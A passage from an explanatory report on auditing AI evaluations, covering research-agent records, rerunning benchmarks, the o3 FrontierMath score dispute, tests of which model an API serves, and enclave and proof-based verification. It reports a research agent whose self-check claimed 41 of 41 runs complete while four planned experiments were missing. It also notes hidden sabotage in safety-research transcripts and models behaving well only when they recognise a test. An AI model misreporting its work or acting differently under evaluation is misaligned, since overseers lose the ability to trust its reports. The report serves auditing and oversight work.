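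*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a working implementation of the first three requirements. The agent commits each plan to version control before the experiments that use it, and may add to the record but not rewrite it. The record contains every instruction from a person and marks each claim as exploratory or not. A single command regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model, so an auditor can repeat that step with little compute. Repeating it confirms that the numbers follow from the saved outputs, but not that the experiments were sound.

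Keeping failed runs also helps an auditor classify what went wrong. *RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting misconduct by research agents, has a ledger of goals, constraints and results that includes unsuccessful and incomplete runs. It treats a description that contradicts the records as misreporting, and a result with no record as fabrication. The fabrication label is safe only if the agent couldn't have run anything outside the log, since otherwise a missing record may just mean a lost file.

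The simplest way to meet the third requirement is to stop agents and people from typing results into a report. In *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, Zhou and Yu (2026) use a script to insert every number from a registered source. This prevents copying errors, but somebody still has to check that the script points to the right run. Their rules also bar whoever produced a piece of work from approving it, although one person in their small laboratory held both the operating and adjudicating roles. They had no control group and don't claim that the rules improve research.

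Agents' attempts to check their own work show most clearly why a separate auditor is needed. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found 58 in which the agent had been too lenient with its own work. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings each, but its launch program included only one of the settings. The agent then built its completeness check from the launch program's list instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments were missing. An auditor should therefore start from the original instructions and draw up its own list of what the agent had to do. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors still often miss deliberately hidden flaws, even with extensive records.

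## Rerunning an evaluation with full or limited access

An auditor who has read all 500 logs of the coding example still doesn't know whether the model would pass 60% of the same tasks again, or 60% of new ones. Finding out requires rerunning the evaluation, and Reuel and colleagues found that outside parties rarely do this.

An auditor with full access can run the same model, code and test items. Most outsiders have less access. They may pay to use a model that the host can change at any time, or they may be unable to use the tested version at all.

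### Fixing the tolerance

Two runs almost never give the same score, so the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a gap counts as a disagreement. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems without changing anything. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 10 of the 45 pairs of runs (22%) differed by 3 points or more. Treating a 3-point gap as a real change would have produced a false alarm for each of those pairs, while a paired test on the individual problems produced no false alarms.

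The tolerance for a gap between the reported and rerun scores should depend on the decision the score will inform. A buyer choosing between models 20 points apart can accept an error of 10 points, but a buyer choosing between models with similar scores can't. The auditor then needs enough tasks to tell whether the gap is within the tolerance. A rerun on 20 tasks will rarely find a statistically significant difference, but that isn't evidence that the scores agree. The auditor can confirm agreement only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance.

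Suppose the auditor in the coding example reruns the evaluation on 200 new tasks. The interval for the gap between the original and new scores extends about 8 points either way, so the rerun can confirm agreement to within 10 points if the scores differ by less than about 2. Confirming agreement to within 5 points would take at least 1,400 new tasks, even if the two scores were identical.

### Choosing the items

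An auditor looking for faulty items needs to check far fewer. If 5% of the items are faulty, the chance that 59 randomly chosen items are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item. If only 1% are faulty, the auditor must check 299 items for the same chance.

This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty item. An auditor who recognises only four out of five faulty items needs to check 74 items instead of 59. Finding no faults in 59 items supports the claim that at most about 5% are faulty, but it doesn't show that none are. If the auditor finds one, the true share could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%.

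Checking the score itself takes a different calculation. Suppose the model passes 104 of 200 new tasks, or 52%, against the claimed 60% on 500. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.52 × 0.48/200), or 4.2 points. The 8-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 16 points, so the result justifies testing the model on more tasks but does not yet refute the claim.

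The formula also assumes that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones. The auditor can test this by running a few other models on both sets. If their scores all drop by about 8 points, the new tasks are harder. If only the audited model's score drops, contamination becomes more likely.

If the 200 tasks come from the original 500, the formula doesn't apply because both samples contain the same tasks, so the auditor should compare the results task by task. Suppose the model passed 118 of the 200 the first time and 104 the second, with 22 passed only in the first run and 8 only in the second. The drop is 7 points with a standard error of 2.7, or 2.6 standard errors. Thirty fair coin tosses would split 22–8 or more unevenly less than 2% of the time. The smaller drop is stronger evidence because the comparison is paired, but it bears only on reproduction, not replication.

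### Changing one condition at a time

An auditor who gets 52% with a different host, a newer scaffold and new tasks can't tell which of them lowered the score. A better plan goes through the changes in order:

1. Rerun the original setup on a random sample of the original tasks.
2. Change the host and keep everything else.
3. Return to the original host and change the scaffold.
4. Return to the original scaffold and use new tasks.

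At the coding example's price of $1 per task, four runs of 200 tasks would cost $800. Conditions can also interact. For example, a higher token limit may help only if the scaffold uses the extra tokens, so testing a new limit and a new scaffold separately can miss an effect that appears only when both change.

The model is the hardest condition to keep fixed, because a host can alter it without notice. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) demonstrates a daily check that needs few questions. NinjaHawk first asked Claude Opus 5.5 each of 2,336 questions four times. The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, so those questions were of little use for detecting small changes. NinjaHawk kept a fixed panel of 78 questions that the model sometimes solved, and asked them every day.

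Accuracy on the panel was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Each change had a standard error of 1.8 points, and neither reached the project's preregistered threshold. A drop of less than about 3.5 points could have gone undetected. A drop that small amounts to fewer than three questions on the panel, so the effect on the full pool would be tiny unless the other questions changed too. Measurements began about two and a half days after the launch, so they can't show any earlier changes.

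### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known rerun of a developer's headline score changed several conditions at once. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created and keeps mostly private. In December 2024, OpenAI presented its then-unreleased model o3. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems and that o3 could exceed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports. OpenAI's published results also included a lower-bound score, so 25% was the top of a range.

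In January 2025, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says the company commissioned the 300 problems that form its core. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. Epoch AI had kept a separate set of problems private, and OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch AI conceded that it had not been clear enough about the relationship, which had raised concerns among the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

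Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was legitimate but added that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete", as quoted in Paul Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its results, in which the released model solved about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
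|---|---|---|
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | A version not yet released | The public version |
| Computing per problem | "Aggressive" settings | Less |
| Problems | An earlier version of FrontierMath | An updated version |
| Tester's link to the benchmark | Funded it and had many solutions | Created it, with OpenAI's money |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which would be nearly three standard errors even if both evaluations had used only 100 problems. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to having tuned the released model for speed. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* adds that Epoch AI named differences in the testing process as another possible cause.

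Nobody has published the runs that would separate these causes. Testing the public o3 with several amounts of compute, on both versions of the problem set, would have shown how much each contributed. Only OpenAI could have rerun the December model. Epoch AI tested a different model, with a different procedure and a different version of the problem set, so its result is not a failed reproduction. It does measure what mattered to customers, the performance of the model they could buy.

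The gap is also only weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, because training on them would presumably have helped the released version too. A direct test would compare o3's scores on the problems OpenAI had with its scores on problems OpenAI had never seen. OpenAI's access mattered mainly because readers took FrontierMath for an independent test and couldn't ask for that comparison. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. The same disclosure in December 2024 would have prevented much of the dispute.

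### Findings that no longer hold for newer models

Rerunning a test can also give a different result because models have improved, even if the original finding was correct for the model it described. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), and these models rarely invented citations.

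They did this for 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to effect size by model release date, then compared the trend's value in September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

| Verdict | Findings | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts |
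| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Susceptibility to jailbreaks, preferring longer answers when grading |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models favoring their own output when grading |

Most of the findings had expired or weakened considerably within 15 months of publication. These were famous findings, and many were about failures that developers had good reason to fix, so less prominent results may last longer. An expired finding can also remain true of individual models, because findings are judged by the trend across all models.

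Researchers who test only new models can't tell whether an earlier finding has expired or was wrong from the start. They need the original model, or a close substitute, but hosts often withdraw old models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked the 15 models it had named and found that ten were no longer available by August 2026. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists 83 papers that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, other researchers had 322 days after publication to rerun the work before the model's scheduled retirement.

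Slow publication leaves less time to rerun an evaluation before the model is withdrawn. According to *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), the median model in 1,845 comparative studies was 474 days old when the study appeared online. A paper should therefore name the model in its main claim, so that the claim stays true after the model is gone. For example, "GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations" is better than "language models invent citations", which may stop being true.

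### Verifying a run without full access

Four methods let an auditor check part of a claim without getting the model's weights.

| Method | What it can show | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical identity test | Whether a service's answers differ from those of a reference model | Often under a dollar | The cause of a difference, and what the service does on other days |
| Hash commitment | That nobody changed a file after a certain date | Almost nothing | Whether the evaluator used that file |
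| Attestation by secure hardware | That specified code, model and data produced the result | From a few percent extra to many times the normal price | Flaws in the hardware, and runs nobody published |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That hidden weights produce the stated result on stated data | Very heavy computation | Everything outside the model's arithmetic |

None of the four shows whether the test was good. If the coding example's tests reject 40 correct fixes, a perfect proof will still confirm the resulting score of 60%.

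### Testing which model a service provides

Programs send requests to a hosted model and receive its answers through an interface called an *API*. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether an API is serving the advertised model. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collecting ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each prompt. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

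Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 10 positions on average, as do two answers from the API, but an answer from the copy and an answer from the API match at only 7. The test statistic is 10 + 10 − 2 × 7 = 6. It would be close to zero if the copy and the API were running the same model. To see whether 6 could have arisen by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

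In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected the typical alteration, such as quantisation, 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. The test flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

The test is weaker in other settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that its detection rate for quantisation of a smaller model was usually below 20%. Different inference software could also make the test fail when the weights were right. A failed test therefore shows that the service behaves differently, but doesn't prove that the host has cheated.

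A dishonest host could use a cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with a test that needs only one API answer per prompt, so the auditor can send varied prompts that look like ordinary use. The test ranks each API answer among many answers from a local copy of the model the host claims to serve. If the two models are identical, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank.

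Auditors have no local copy of a closed model, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this by repeatedly asking each service simple questions that have a few possible answers. Models are also bad at picking random numbers, and each model favors different numbers. Queen and Zou found that this bias had become stronger. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses it to help identify a model from repeated one-token answers.

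An auditor who reruns a test through a reseller may unknowingly get a different model and wrongly blame the original evaluator. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that 187 academic papers had used. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the three services they examined. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity check. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with a different model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that a service that passes the check may change later.

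Continuous monitoring can detect such changes. Some APIs report the probabilities of the tokens they choose, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) estimates that tracking them costs $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 for repeated equality tests. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. This method shows when a service changed, but not whether it was serving the right model when monitoring began.

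### Commitments made before testing

A developer can publish a hash of the model's weights before an evaluation, and the evaluator can publish hashes of the items, the grading code and the analysis plan. If anyone later questions the result, the developer and evaluator can reveal the files so that others can check them against the hashes.

If a file's contents are easy to guess, evaluators have to add a long random string to it before hashing. Otherwise, an outsider could work out a committed score in the coding example by hashing all 501 possible results. Evaluators also have to put their commitments in a public register that nobody can edit, because they could otherwise commit to ten analysis plans and reveal only the one that gave the best score.

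Commitments help with sampling too. Once the evaluator has committed to the logs, the auditor can choose 59 of them using a random number from a later public lottery draw. This prevents the evaluator from cleaning up the chosen logs and the auditor from picking the worst ones. But commitments don't show that the committed weights produced the answers, so a developer could commit to one model and run another. Secure hardware and mathematical proofs are meant to address this problem.

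### Attestation by secure hardware

A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to evaluate a model when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the questions:

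1. The enclave starts from a public software image, and the chip signs a measurement of it.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. Each then sends its files in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

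If the developer also serves customers from an enclave, those customers can verify that their answers come from the audited model. Such a check would have settled the dispute over Llama 4's leaderboard score.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. Running it inside the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost over a graphics chip at 21.7 times, but that matches the price without the enclave. Using their price with the enclave, the ratio is about 48 times. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

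Newer chips remove most of that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a speed loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for the company Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection holds.

Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop even attackers with physical access to the machine. By contrast, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says that enclaves are designed to resist software attacks and that their physical surroundings need a separate assessment. On that view, a developer shouldn't host its own audit in its own building. Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker. Running the audit on several makers' chips reduces the risk of a false result, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the weights or the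 questions.

Even with attestation, a developer could also test ten variants in enclaves and publish only the statement for the one that scored best, unless the system logs every run when it starts. If the enclave releases only an overall score, nobody can check the transcripts for copied solutions or grading errors. The parties could agree to run a scanner for such problems inside the enclave and publish its counts with the score.

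### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) specifies such a proof for evaluations. The model's architecture, the evaluation data, a commitment to the weights and the claimed result are public. The proof shows that the committed weights give that result on that data, without revealing them. The auditor doesn't have to rerun the model or trust a chip maker.

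Producing such proofs takes a great deal of computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied the technique to DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest open models of its time, and predicts that GPUs would make its slow CPU implementation several orders of magnitude faster. Checking a proof is quicker, but *NanoZK* (2026) projects that it would still take about six minutes on one CPU thread, or 30 seconds on twelve, for a 12-layer model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019.

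For now, the method suits a short, fixed test of a small model better than an agent evaluation. The coding example uses 200 million input tokens, and much of what matters happens outside the model, in the tools and test suites. The evaluation data in zkLLMPoT are public, so a private benchmark would need a different design.

### How much access outside auditors get

Evaluators use these methods because the information they need is often valuable to someone else. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, since a developer that shares its weights risks losing a very expensive asset, and an evaluator that shares its questions runs much the same risks as if it had published them.

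Enclaves have begun to solve this in practice. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a joint evaluation that Anthropic and the UK's AISI tried in 2024 using public stand-ins, GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the first evaluation to protect both a proprietary frontier-class model and confidential test data took place in 2026. OpenMined makes the software used in both evaluations.

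Different levels of access allow different checks:

| What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The public service | Ordinary reruns and identity tests |
| A version without safeguards | Tests of dangerous capabilities without refusals |
| Logs and full reasoning | Checks for cheating and grading errors |
| Weights and internal activity (*white-box* access) | Tests of whether the model recognises an evaluation and behaves differently |
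| Access like an employee's | Checks on discarded runs, internal use and safety procedures |

Developers can benefit from giving evaluators more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that deeper access made government testers more effective at finding weaknesses, though this is the company's own account.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need white-box access because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) goes further, arguing that evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as staff, because outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using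 earlier versions internally for months, and some recent incidents began during such internal use. Apollo is preparing to take on this role itself, so it has an interest in the proposal.

By September 2026, leading companies had committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) objects that such access is not itself evidence. An evaluator may spend a month inside a company and still produce nothing that readers can use, for instance because the company chose the experiments or must approve every published sentence. The announcement of an outside review should therefore state which questions the evaluators asked, what they were not allowed to see and whether the company could change their report.

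### Independence

Evaluators can lose independence as they gain access. An evaluator who works in a developer's offices learns more than one with a public account, but depends on the developer for permission to return. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

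An evaluator can be a separate organisation from the developer without being independent of it. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) defines a third-party evaluation as one by an organisation distinct from the developer. Epoch AI meets this definition, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark that Epoch AI used to test OpenAI's model. Epoch AI still published a score far below OpenAI's, so funding alone doesn't show that a result is biased. Readers still need to know about the funding, who chose the tests, and whether the evaluator could publish without the developer's consent.

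California and dozens of countries want to make audits compulsory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Developers could then no longer respond to an unwelcome finding by not inviting an auditor the next time. But if the law lets them choose and pay their own auditors, developers could still look for lenient ones.
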